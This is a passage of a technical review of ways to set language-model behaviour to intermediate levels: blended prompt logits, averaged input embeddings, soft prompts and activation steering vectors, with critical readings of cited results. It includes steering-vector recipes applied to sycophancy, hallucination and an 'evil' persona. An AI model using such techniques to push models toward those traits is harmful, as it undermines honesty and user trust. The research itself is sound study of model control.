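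These correlations are not evidence about intermediate settings, though, because none of the settings tested lies between the two prompts. The researchers sampled λ from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. Prompt A described the high end of the trait, so λ = 0 is that prompt alone, and λ = −1 would be the low-end prompt alone. The other six settings lie beyond one of these endpoints. At λ = −10, for example, the formula takes ten times the low prompt's logits and subtracts nine times the high prompt's. The experiment shows that exaggerating a trait in either direction moves the payout the expected way, which could be true even if every setting between the prompts led to $0 or $50.

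A second experiment used the cooperative board game Pandemic, in which players move between cities to contain outbreaks of disease. The model received a report that pointed to one city and a chat message from its partner that suggested another. One endpoint prompt emphasised tactics and the other social relations. The researchers ran 12 scenarios at each of eight coefficients. As the coefficient moved towards tactics, the model followed its partner's suggestion less often (correlation −0.82). In its stated reasons, words about collaboration became rarer (−0.65) and mentions of the city from the report became more common (0.56).

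Each decision in this game goes to one city or the other, so an intermediate setting can only change how often the model chooses each city. This mixed behaviour is the right kind if the aim is to simulate a player who listens to a partner about half the time. The explanations could have been graded, with individual replies weighing both considerations, but counting words across replies can't show whether they were.

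### Imitating one particular player

Yeh and colleagues tried to imitate one person by looking for the coefficient that best fitted that person's moves over five games of Pandemic, 25 turns in all. A planning program proposed the best three or five moves at each turn. Two versions of Google's open model Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion weights, then compared these moves in pairs, which gave each move a probability. Lower perplexity means the model gave higher probabilities to the moves the person made.

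| Model and number of moves | Tactical prompt alone | Best blend reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, three moves | 3.95 | 3.92 (contrastive, λ = −5) |
| Gemma 12B, five moves | 5.00 | 4.84 (contrastive, λ = 1) |
| Gemma 4B, three moves | 3.67 | 3.97 (contrastive, λ = 1) |
| Gemma 4B, five moves | 5.31 | 4.93 (mixture, weight 1 on the tactical prompt) |

In the paper's table, contrastive decoding in favour of tactics (a positive λ) did best in only one of the four comparisons, Gemma 12B with five moves, although the paper states that it did best in most of them. In another comparison, amplifying the social prompt did best, and in a third, no blend beat the tactical prompt alone. The gains are also small. For scale, an even guess among five moves that include the right one has a perplexity of 5.

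An inconsistency in the table casts further doubt on the differences. Mixture decoding with all its weight on the tactical prompt should give the same results as using that prompt alone. Yet the two have perplexities of 15.79 and 5.00 for Gemma 12B with five moves, and 10.37 and 3.67 for Gemma 4B with three moves. These gaps are far larger than any improvement in the table. The order of the two moves in a comparison also affected the choice in close to half of cases. With one player and this much noise, the experiment is not good evidence that a coefficient can capture an individual's style of play.

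The researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate λ from a reply, using the dictator game and two similar games. They sampled λ from −10 to 2 in steps of 0.5, so only one of the 25 settings, −0.5, lay strictly between the prompts. The network's typical error was between 1.1 and 1.7, depending on the trait. The two prompts are only 1 apart, so the network was too imprecise to place a reply between them.

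### Sliders for phrases in a prompt

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* applies log averaging to single phrases. The user writes an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a funny blog post, and turns "funny" into a slider. At every token, the program runs the model with and without the phrase:

log-probability = without the phrase + λ × (with the phrase − without the phrase)

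As in *DIAL*, a coefficient of 1 is ordinary prompting. The slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5, so only the 0.5 setting interpolates between the two prompts, and the four settings above 1 extrapolate. For choices such as the number of paragraphs, the program changes the words of the prompt instead, because half of an exact instruction has no obvious meaning.

In the published examples, single texts do seem to change by degrees. One example is an announcement of a campus sustainability day. At 0 it is a plain invitation. At 1 it gains an exclamation mark and a slightly warmer closing sentence. At 2 it opens with a call to get ready to make a difference, and at 3 it includes a call to show love for a greener future. The facts stay the same. A few selected examples can't show how often texts change this gradually.

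The researchers also compared the method with numeric instructions in the prompt. With the open model Qwen3-8B, they generated texts for 100 prompts at seven requested levels, and a judge model rated each attribute's intensity from 1 to 7. Ideally, raising the request by one level would raise the rating by one point, a slope of 1. The average slope was 0.61 for the decoding method and 0.32 for numeric instructions. The decoding method also did better when several attributes changed at once, but in a second analysis with a different judge, the slope fell from 0.74 with one attribute to 0.43 with three.

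The results varied widely between attributes. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with numeric instructions to 0.99 with mixing, and the slope for "anger" rose from 0.17 to 0.81. Five of the 35 attributes did worse with mixing, including "friendly", which fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and "generous", which fell from 0.31 to −0.08, meaning that turning the dial up made the text slightly less generous. Perhaps the model is so friendly by default that these phrases barely change its predictions, but the researchers did not test this.

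The test also covered a different range from the slider. The researchers tested seven values of λ, spaced evenly from −10 to 10 in steps of 3.33. They concluded that the effect increased until about 3.33 and then levelled off, and chose 3 as the slider's maximum. But 3.33 was the first setting above 0, so the effect may have levelled off at a lower value. The test shows that the method has a wider range than numeric instructions, but it doesn't show whether 0.5 gives half the effect of 1, because it included no setting between 0 and 1.

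Twelve people then used the sliders and an ordinary chat interface to reproduce given texts, such as a formal email to a manager. The raters checked four features of each result, and the slider system averaged 3.61 out of 4, compared with 3.31 for chat. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.3 out of 7 with the sliders and 4.1 with chat. One complained that when they asked the chat interface for a text half as long, it produced one a fifth as long. The slider system also included a history of versions, suggested preferences, and highlights showing which words each slider had affected, so the blending of predictions may not account for all of the improvement. Participants also had to learn the scale, and one described trying the maximum first to find the boundary.

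### Amplifying a prompt

Most published uses of contrastive decoding aim to strengthen a prompt, and their results suggest roughly where amplification begins to do harm. A study by He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to describe films to users who had named a favourite genre. The coefficient ranged from −1, at which the model ignores the user's preference, to 3. Fifteen people rated how personal 70 of the descriptions were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the coefficient. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at a coefficient of 3. At 4 and above, the method typically ran into numerical problems.

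The same formula can strengthen a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, by contrasting it with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". For formatting instructions, which agree with the model's training, coefficients of 0.5 to 1 work best and 2 often reduces accuracy. Behaviour that conflicts with the training needs a larger coefficient. When a prompt asks for text suited to a six-year-old, Qwen2.5 14B normally writes 3.4 school grades above that level, and a coefficient of 2 reduces the gap to 1.8 grades.

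Amplifying the system prompt also has side effects. At a coefficient of 2, Llama 3.1 8B can play a person who is bad at a subject more convincingly, but its accuracy when told to do well drops from 83.5% to 65.5%. When a prompt tells a model to refuse off-topic questions, contrasting that prompt with the default assistant can make the model refuse relevant questions too. Contrasting it with an opposite prompt, describing an assistant that answers everything, largely avoids this in Llama 3.1 8B. At a coefficient of 2, the model refuses 55% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, and still accepts 97% of relevant ones. In the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the same contrast reduces refusals of off-topic questions from 66% to 54%.

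### Blending more than two prompts

The formulas extend to several traits by adding one difference for each trait to a shared neutral prompt. With two contexts, each with a coefficient of 1, the sum is the first context plus the second minus the neutral prompt. Because this sum is not an average of the three, a blend can extrapolate even though neither coefficient exceeds 1.

He et al. tried this with a user who has a deadline the next day. In one context the user wanted to spend evenings with family, and in the other they wanted to stay late at work. With both coefficients at 1, the reply acknowledged the family, stressed the work and went through possible scenarios. With both at 2, it became incoherent, with phrases such as "spend time at evenings to endure families critical projects". Compatible contexts can interfere too. When a user was both hungry and adventurous, coefficients of 1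 produced a list of restaurants in Tokyo with little sign of adventure. The researchers attributed this to one context having a stronger meaning than the other, so equal coefficients do not guarantee equal influence.

Each added trait also requires another pass through the model per token. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes a method that could avoid this. It adjusts edits to the model's activations until they reproduce the log-space blended distribution, for coefficients between 0 and 1.

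## Averaging the input embeddings of two prompts

Averaging two prompts before the model reads them takes one pass through the model per token, instead of the two that mixing predictions takes. A program looks up the input embeddings of prompts A and B and averages them position by position:

blended vector at position i = (1 − α) × A's vector at position i + α × B's vector at position i

The model processes these vectors like any other prompt and replies in ordinary tokens. The method requires little programming because the Hugging Face software library accepts vectors in place of text. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) used this library in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*.

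### Lining up the prompts

The formula requires each token in one prompt to be paired with a token in the other. Suppose prompt A is "You share money fairly" and prompt B is "You always keep all the money", with one token per word. Position 2 blends "share" with "always", position 4 blends "fairly" with "all", and the last two words of B have nothing to pair with.

The simplest solution is to use a template in which one word differs, such as "You are a generous player" and "You are a selfish player". The two words must still split into the same number of tokens, which depends on the model's tokenizer. Marro and colleagues blended pairs of nouns in otherwise identical questions and discarded every case in which the questions differed in length. This removed 41% of cases across six models, and 66% for Llama 2 13B and Phi-3 Medium.

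Another option is to pad the shorter prompt with zeros. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) did this to average pairs of maths problems, weighting each token's vector by the attention it received. They then prompted the model to copy out the blended input as text. This produced only a "partial example", which a larger model had to turn into a proper problem after being shown both originals. Small models trained on the finished problems improved at maths, but it is impossible to tell how coherent the blend itself was, because the larger model helped write those problems.

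In many models, padding the shorter prompt with zeros also leaves the end of the longer prompt almost unblended. Averaging a word's vector evenly with zeros halves its length but doesn't change its direction. These models rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer's computations, so the first layer processes the word at nearly full strength.

### Vectors that match no word

Even when the prompts are well aligned, the averaged vectors may have an unsuitable direction or length. If two embeddings are perpendicular and one is three times as long as the other, their equal-weight average points 18° away from the longer one, not halfway between them at 45°. If two perpendicular embeddings each have a length of 1, their average has a length of 0.71.

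*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) describes this problem in models that generate text by filling in several blanks at once. The researchers blended the embedding that marks a blank with an average of the embeddings of likely words for that position, and the two were almost perpendicular. They therefore used spherical interpolation, which turns steadily from one direction to the other while keeping the length fixed. The embeddings of the likely words pointed in more similar directions, so a plain average was adequate for them. The distortion may also be mild for pairs such as "generous" and "selfish", which can fill the same position in a sentence, but the study did not test opposed words.

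### Blended fruit, animals and logical operators

Marro and colleagues first demonstrated blending on a few hand-picked examples. They put a blend of "apples" and "bananas" into the question "Are ★ red?", where the star marks the blended word. As the blend moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3 8B's prediction changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". Asked whether the blend is a fruit, the model answered "yes" throughout. It also always classed a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but its answer on whether the blend meows depended on where the blend lay between the two words. They also blended "water" and "juice" and asked whether the result is a drink and whether it contains sugar.

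The probabilities change smoothly, but the behaviour is mixed because each sampled answer is still either "yes" or "no". The same applies to the logical operators. AND and OR differ only when exactly one of two statements is true, in which case AND gives false and OR gives true. Given a blend of the two words' embeddings, the models behaved as if the operator were "fuzzy", with a truth value between 0 and 1. Marro and colleagues saw similar effects between AND and its opposite, NAND, and between AND and XOR, which is true when exactly one statement is true. The evidence consists of plotted examples, and the models often got the unblended operators wrong.

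When asked an open question about the most common colour of the apple-banana blend, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral gave "green" at intermediate settings, and Gemma 2 partly did so. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so "green" is an acceptable answer under either prompt.

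Averaging the input embeddings of two prompts may resemble averaging their log-probabilities, which favours tokens that both prompts allow. Kawamura and colleagues found direct evidence for this. They compared the predictions from blended inputs with two averages of the predictions from the unblended inputs, one of log-probabilities and one of probabilities, using a distance measure that is 0 for identical distributions. In all four models, the predictions were closer to the log-probability average (distances of 0.002 to 0.084) than to the probability average (0.050 to 0.220). They used spherical blends and models that were not of the usual word-by-word kind, so the result may not carry over to averaged prompts in a chat model. If it does, averaging embeddings should produce moderate answers mainly where both prompts allow them.

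### How evenly the answers change

Marro and colleagues measured the effect of interpolation systematically, using 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair. One question was about a property that both objects have, one was about a property that neither has, and two were about a property that only one has. They interpolated between the two objects in 40 steps and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

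They measured unevenness as the steepest slope along the way divided by the total range of the output. If the coefficient runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly even change scores 1. The earlier example of blending two logits scores about 2.1. The models averaged 6.2, ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3 Medium. For an S-shaped curve, a score of 6.2 means four fifths of the change happens within less than a fifth of the coefficient's range. A user who tried only 0, 0.5 and 1 could easily miss that interval. Outputs can also change suddenly when a user interpolates between two prompts' internal activations.

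However, the average probably overstates the problem. Half of the questions should have the same answer for both objects. On those questions the output barely changes, and dividing by its tiny range turns a small fluctuation into a high score. Averaging separately over the questions whose answer changes would be more informative.

In 21% of cases, at least one intermediate setting also gave a probability of "yes" or "no" that was at least 5 percentage points above or below both endpoint values. The share ranged from 10% for Gemma 2 to 32% for Llama 3. A prompt halfway between "generous" and "selfish" might therefore make a model more generous than either endpoint does, and noticing this would require testing the endpoints as well.

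Marro and colleagues got clearer intermediate answers by weakening words instead of blending them. They gave a model a sentence containing "apple" four times, asked how many fruits it mentions, and reduced the weight of the repeated words in the attention calculation. As the weight fell, Llama 3's most likely answer passed through every number from 4 to 1. Across 200 such prompts, 68% of the expected numbers became the most likely answer at some weight, compared with 26% if the answer had never changed. A single output can be intermediate in this task because there are whole numbers between 1 and 4.

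### Shifting a robot from one instruction to another

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) blended whole instructions for a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller, π0, is built on a language model and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it failed when told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

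Li replaced the new instruction with a blend of the two familiar ones, using the usual weighted average. The coefficient was not fixed:

α = steps taken so far ÷ λ, up to a maximum of 1

Here λ is roughly the number of steps a task normally takes. So the robot starts with the first instruction, which gets it to pick up the cream cheese, and gradually shifts to the second, which sends it to the cabinet.

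A second version leaves the new instruction in place and edits the activations of its tokens in the model's layers. For each familiar task, Li averaged these activations over 20 demonstrations to get a stored representation, T₁ or T₂. At each step the program adds the following to the current activations:

(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂ − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁]

This simplifies to (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂). The edit pushes fully towards the first task at α = 0 and fully towards the second at α = 1.

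Li tested two sets of ten new tasks, with ten runs per task:

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction alone | 2% | 16% |
| Blending input embeddings | 42% | 41% |
| Switching instructions halfway | 72% | 66% |
| Blending internal representations | 85% | 81% |
| Both kinds of blending | 85% | 69% |

Blending the input embeddings helped a great deal, but switching abruptly between the two instructions helped more. The switch came at λ/2 steps, when the gradual blend reaches its midpoint, so the main difference is that the switch skips the intermediate settings. Those settings seem to have hurt more than they helped, perhaps because the words of the two instructions did not line up.

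The better results from internal representations are not evidence for a midpoint either. At α = 0.5 the added term is zero, so a robot held there would have only the new instruction, which on its own succeeded in 2% and 16% of runs. The method also depends on that instruction, since success fell to 33% and 18% when Li replaced it with blanks.

One task failed completely even with the internal method. When told to move the bowl that was next to the plate onto the stove, the robot kept putting the bowl on the plate, as in the first familiar task. Li suspects that the second task's representation was too weak or that the first task's was too strong to remove.

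The robot had also learned less about objects than its success suggests. It associated each name with a place, so when told to pick up the wine bottle, it reached for the spot where the bottle had stood in training, even when orange juice was there instead. Blending joined the first half of one memorised movement to the second half of another, which is closer to combining two behaviours than to producing an intermediate one.

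### Blending learned prompts

A soft prompt is a series of input vectors that researchers train directly, without choosing words. They can give two soft prompts the same number of vectors, which avoids unequal lengths. Early work used blends of soft prompts mainly as a starting point for more training. *SPoT* (2021) started from a weighted sum of prompts learned on other tasks.

In *Task Prompt Vectors*, Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024) subtracted each soft prompt's random starting values from its trained values, then added the differences for two tasks together. If both prompts started from the same values, adding half of each difference to those values gives the midpoint between the trained prompts. Adding both differences in full goes past the midpoint, so this kind of sum can extrapolate, as a sum of prompt contrasts can.

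They also tested whether a learned difference still works when added to a different random starting point. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B DeepSeek model, scores changed by at most 0.4 points out of 100. For the much smaller T5-base, the score on a question-sorting task fell from 95.5 to 26.5. So a good soft prompt can stop working when its vectors move, at least in a small, older model.

Performance can also drop between two good solutions. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) interpolated between pairs of trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into a model. When the two adapters started from different random values, performance fell significantly between them. Fully retrained models did not generally have this problem. Soft prompts are also small and start from random values, so they may have the same weakness, but they would need their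 own test because they are inputs rather than weights.

Behaviours can also be combined without averaging. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one input vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. To combine two behaviours, they placed both vectors in the input, joined by a third trained to mean "and". The method has no setting for applying a behaviour partially, but it satisfied several requirements at once more often than written instructions did. The "and" vector also worked for behaviours absent from its training.

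### Degrees of a personality trait

None of these experiments averages the embeddings of two opposed character descriptions and checks whether individual replies show the trait moderately. Results on nouns, operators and robot tasks are weak evidence that this would work, because a model can treat a blended noun as a plausible object and still be unable to write a moderately agreeable reply.

The nearest evidence is *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), which describes a small network trained to turn five personality scores, each from 0 to 100, into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. The training data included questionnaire answers calculated from the target scores and conversations by people with known scores. A second stage of training made the replies more natural. The network is non-linear and learns where the intermediate settings lie, so its vectors for a score of 50 need not be the average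 of those for 0 and 100.

Cho and colleagues tested three open models on two questionnaires kept out of training. The measured scores correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99. The typical error was 9 to 12 points, compared with 18 to 25 for a prompt that states the scores in words and 29 for always guessing 50. The answers probably shifted gradually with the target scores, because the training had explicitly paired middling scores with the neutral option.

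The evidence from conversation is weaker. Cho and colleagues had two simulated speakers with random profiles talk for ten turns, and asked judges which speaker showed more of a given trait. Human judges were right 79% of the time, compared with 73% when the scores were stated in an ordinary prompt, and they rated the conversations slightly less natural (68 out of 100 against 74). This test doesn't show that the method produces intermediate levels of a trait, because judges can pick the more extraverted speaker even if neither is moderately extraverted. If a model made every speaker with a score below 50 shy and every other speaker outgoing, judges could be right whenever the two scores fell on opposite sides of 50, and by guessing the rest they would average 75%.

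## Extracting a behaviour vector and adding it to the activations

Steering with a vector removes the need to line up two prompts word by word. The researcher uses contrasting prompts only once, to calculate a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space that represents the behaviour. The researcher then gives the model an ordinary prompt and adds a multiple of the vector to its activations as it generates text.

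### The recipe

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, a version that needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

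The difference between two single words also reflects things other than sentiment, so later methods average over many examples. Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025 for personality traits, under the name persona vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe the pipeline and build on it. The full procedure is:

1. Write contrasting prompts. For each trait, the pipeline produces five instructions that elicit it, five that elicit its opposite, and 20 questions. Combining them gives 100 prompts per side.
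2. Generate ten replies to each prompt, or 1,000 per side.
3. Have judge models score the replies, and discard those that are incoherent or fail to show the requested side of the trait.
4. Record the activations at a chosen layer and average them for each side.
5. Subtract one average from the other to get the vector.
6. Rescale the vector to a standard length, if the strength is to be in standard units.
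7. Choose the layer, token positions and steering strength, and add the scaled vector during generation.

As formulas:

vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

new activation = old activation + α × vector

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 5) for generous replies and (1, 1) for selfish ones. The behaviour vector is the difference, (2, 4). With α = 0.5, we add half of that vector, so an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 4).

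If the vector keeps its original length, adding it at a strength of 1 moves the activation by the whole gap between the two averages. A strength of 0.5 reaches the midpoint only if the activation starts at the selfish average, but in practice the starting point depends on the ordinary prompt. In the dictator game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's default behaviour was about nine tenths of the way from selfish to generous. If its activations were also nine tenths of the way along, reaching the midpoint would take a strength of about −0.4, and a strength of 0.5 would overshoot the generous average.

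### Why half the vector might give half the trait

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents each concept as a direction. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write this as a sum:

activation = amount of concept 1 × direction 1 + amount of concept 2 × direction 2 + … + remainder

Adding 2 units along the humour direction raises the amount of humour by 2. If the directions are perpendicular, every other amount stays the same. Adding 1 unit gives half the increase, but the hypothesis does not guarantee that the later layers turn this into half the effect on the text.

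The directions can't all be perpendicular either, because a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*). A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096, and a model probably represents more concepts than that. The overlap between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If humour and persuasiveness had a cosine of 0.3, adding 2 units of humour would also add 0.6 units along the persuasiveness direction.

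Gao and colleagues also argue that the best direction differs from one text to the next, while the steering vector is an average over many texts. Part of the vector is therefore perpendicular to the best direction for a given text, and this part helps to bring out the trait in some texts and hinders it in others. Its size is predictable, but not whether it will help. Their experiments on 100 concepts support this account. A steering strength that is moderate on average might therefore produce mixed behaviour across texts.

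Better prompts may not make steering vectors more reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from seven kinds of contrasting prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. Even so, their average effects were similar, no kind of prompt was consistently best, and all seven produced effects that varied widely between inputs.

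### Which tokens to use

The researcher must choose which tokens' activations to record. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, used the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate its reply. They avoided answer tokens because their typical activations may differ from those of prompt tokens. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply.

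*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors representing a language worked better when activations were averaged over tokens than when they were taken from the last token. The suggested reason is that the last token is sensitive to punctuation and position. Averaging may also work better for tone, which is likewise spread over a whole text. The last prompt token might suit a decision the model makes in its first word, such as an amount of money, but these experiments don't test that.

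The program can then add the vector to every token, only to the reply, or only at the start. Heyman and Vandeputte found little difference between steering only the reply and steering both the question and the reply. Zhu and Zhu tested steering only the last prompt token or the five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, including politeness and sentiment, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability.

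Brief steering can affect a whole reply by changing its opening words. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it continued with a refusal without further steering. This is a risk for intermediate settings, because steering at half strength may only change how often the reply opens one way or the other. The opening words may not fully explain the effect, though, since brief steering also changed how models formatted a final answer after a long passage of reasoning.

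The strength has to change with the number of tokens. For one part of the attention calculation, Zhu and Zhu derived an approximate conversion:

strength at one token = strength at many tokens × (attention to all the steered tokens ÷ attention to the one token)

If the steered tokens together receive 50% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 10%, a strength of 0.1 on all the steered tokens changes the attention output as much as a strength of 0.5 on the last prompt token alone, though the effect on behaviour may differ. In their behavioural tests of added vectors, Zhu and Zhu tried only strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, which are too far apart to show whether brief steering allows fine control.

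### Which layers to steer

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying many. Turner and colleagues steered the 48-layer GPT-2 XL towards the topic of weddings. About 2% of its texts mentioned weddings without steering, compared with more than 90% when they added the vector at the best layer, the sixth. That is an early layer, but they describe middle layers as most effective in general, so the best layer seems to depend on the behaviour. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, Herbster and colleagues got the best results at about layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. With a strong fixed vector for compassion, coherence fell sharply beyond layer 30.

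Vogels and colleagues tested how well each layer's vector separates examples with the behaviour from those without it, and steered only at layers with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) above 0.7. Heyman and Vandeputte examined which layers prompts affect. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had chosen was either the last layer where the prompt made a large direct contribution or the layer after it.

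Steering several layers can work better than steering one, but not in every model. *First-Order Steering* reports that moving from one layer to all of them raised average adherence to the requested behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model. In a Mistral model, adherence fell from 42.5% to 35.4%. Vectors added at several layers also accumulate in the residual stream, so a strength that works at one layer may be far too high when used at all of them. *Where to Steer* (2026) steers only one layer because this is more practical, but chooses the layer separately for each input.

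### What a strength of 1 means

A steering vector of a given length can be small relative to one model's activations and large relative to another's. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation lengths at the steered layer of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 is therefore 0.6% of the average activation length in the Qwen model, 1.3% in the Gemma model and 29% in the Llama model.

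*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's own length:

new activation = old activation + α × length of old activation × vector of length 1

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation length, so that it is comparable across models of different sizes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) steers with an ordinary coefficient but reports the push relative to the typical activation length at the steered layer.

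Activation lengths also vary within a single text. In the Qwen model above, they averaged 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the reply. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 would lengthen the prompt's activations by about 18%, but the measured increase in the reply was 57%. A strength chosen from the prompt's activations would therefore steer the reply much more strongly than intended.

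Relative strengths still need checking at each layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that how hard a given coefficient pushes depends on the activation length at that layer. In a model with 2 billion weights, this length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard, and coherence collapsed.

The gap between the two endpoints is a more natural unit for interpolation. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vector so that a strength of 1 equals the average distance between the two sets of replies along that direction. It is useful to report strength both as a fraction of this gap, which measures how far the activation moves from one endpoint towards the other, and as a fraction of the activation's length, which measures how large the disturbance is.

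### How prompting changes activations

Steering could imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte added an instruction to a prompt, asking for a trait such as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and generated a reply. They then ran the model on that reply twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. The difference between the two sets of activations shows what the instruction changed at each token.

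The changes were large for some tokens and tiny for others. The largest tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become more or less sycophantic. A constant vector, by contrast, pushes every token equally. Steering a single layer made that layer's activations less like the prompted ones than they were without steering, although later layers partly corrected this.

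Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, the Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns how hard to push each token:

new activation = old activation + α × token strength × vector

token strength = the larger of 0 and (learned weights · old activation + learned constant)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the total for a token is negative, the vector isn't added to that token's activation. The researchers trained the vector and the weights to match the activations that successful prompts produce. The user sets the overall strength α.

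The table shows average trait scores out of 100 for sycophancy, hallucination and an "evil" persona. Each steering method used the strength at which its coherence matched that of prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
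| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The standard method did far worse than prompting when the outputs were equally coherent. Varying the steering strength by token helped considerably when only one layer was steered, but much less when all layers were. The researchers suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens.

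PSR also beat prompting on a benchmark of 500 concepts scored from 0 to 2, by 0.87 to 0.73 on a small Gemma model and 1.12 to 1.08 on a larger one. It did not consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions. With Gemma 2 9B, the best version of PSR followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" can't convey. *Steer Like the LLM* deals with single instructions, and its method does not replace a full system prompt.

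During training, the researchers set α to the judge's score for each reply, so training included some information about degrees of a trait. But they removed replies that scored below half, and their tests measured how much of a trait the model could show while remaining coherent, not whether half the strength produces half as much of the trait.

### Searching for a strength

To compare methods at equal coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte used a binary search:

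1. Start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10.
2. Generate replies at the middle of the range and average their coherence scores.
3. If coherence is above the target, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

If the target coherence is 80 and a strength of 5 gives 40, the search moves to 2.5. If 2.5 gives 90, it moves to 3.75. Ten halvings reduce the range to just under 0.01. The researchers then estimated the trait score at exactly the target coherence by interpolating between the nearest results above and below it.

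This search finds roughly the highest strength that keeps the text acceptable, if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. It does not find an intermediate level of the trait. The same method could be used to search for a target average trait score, but the behaviour could still be mixed.

### Letting the strength depend on the input

Vogels and colleagues limit how strongly they add the vector, so that the activation stays within the usual range for the target behaviour. They record activations from prompts that already produce the behaviour and reduce them to a few dimensions that retain 40% of the variation. They then measure how far an activation lies from the centre of this group using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given distance as larger in directions where the group varies little. The limit is the distance within which 95% of the group lies. At each token, they use a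 formula to find the largest strength that keeps the activation within this limit. If no strength does, they use the one that comes closest.

Suppose the usual range along the vector is from 6 to 14. An activation at 4 could move by at most 10 and one at 9 by at most 5, and either maximum move would end at 14, the far edge of the range. The method therefore sets a maximum for each token, not an intermediate level. Using half the maximum might also leave an activation between the two behaviours' usual ranges, which the limit does not prevent.

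On three open-ended writing tasks, this method corrected an average of 43% to 64% of the replies that lacked the target behaviour, depending on the model. A fixed strength of 1 corrected 26% to 41%. Perplexity was slightly higher with this method in every case, at 3.6 to 6.0 compared with 3.0 to 5.5 for the fixed strength. The researchers tried only two fixed strengths, 1 and 1.5, so a fixed strength tuned for each model might have come closer to this method's correction rate.

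Herbster and colleagues push only those tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary between the two behaviours. One of their methods moves all such tokens to the same target position along the vector. The other reflects them across the boundary:

new position = old position + 2α × (boundary − old position)

With the boundary at 5, a token at 2 moves to 8 when α is 1 and to the boundary itself when α is 0.5. The experiments aimed to restore honesty and compassion under prompts that suppressed them, not to produce the moderate level of either that α = 0.5 might suggest.

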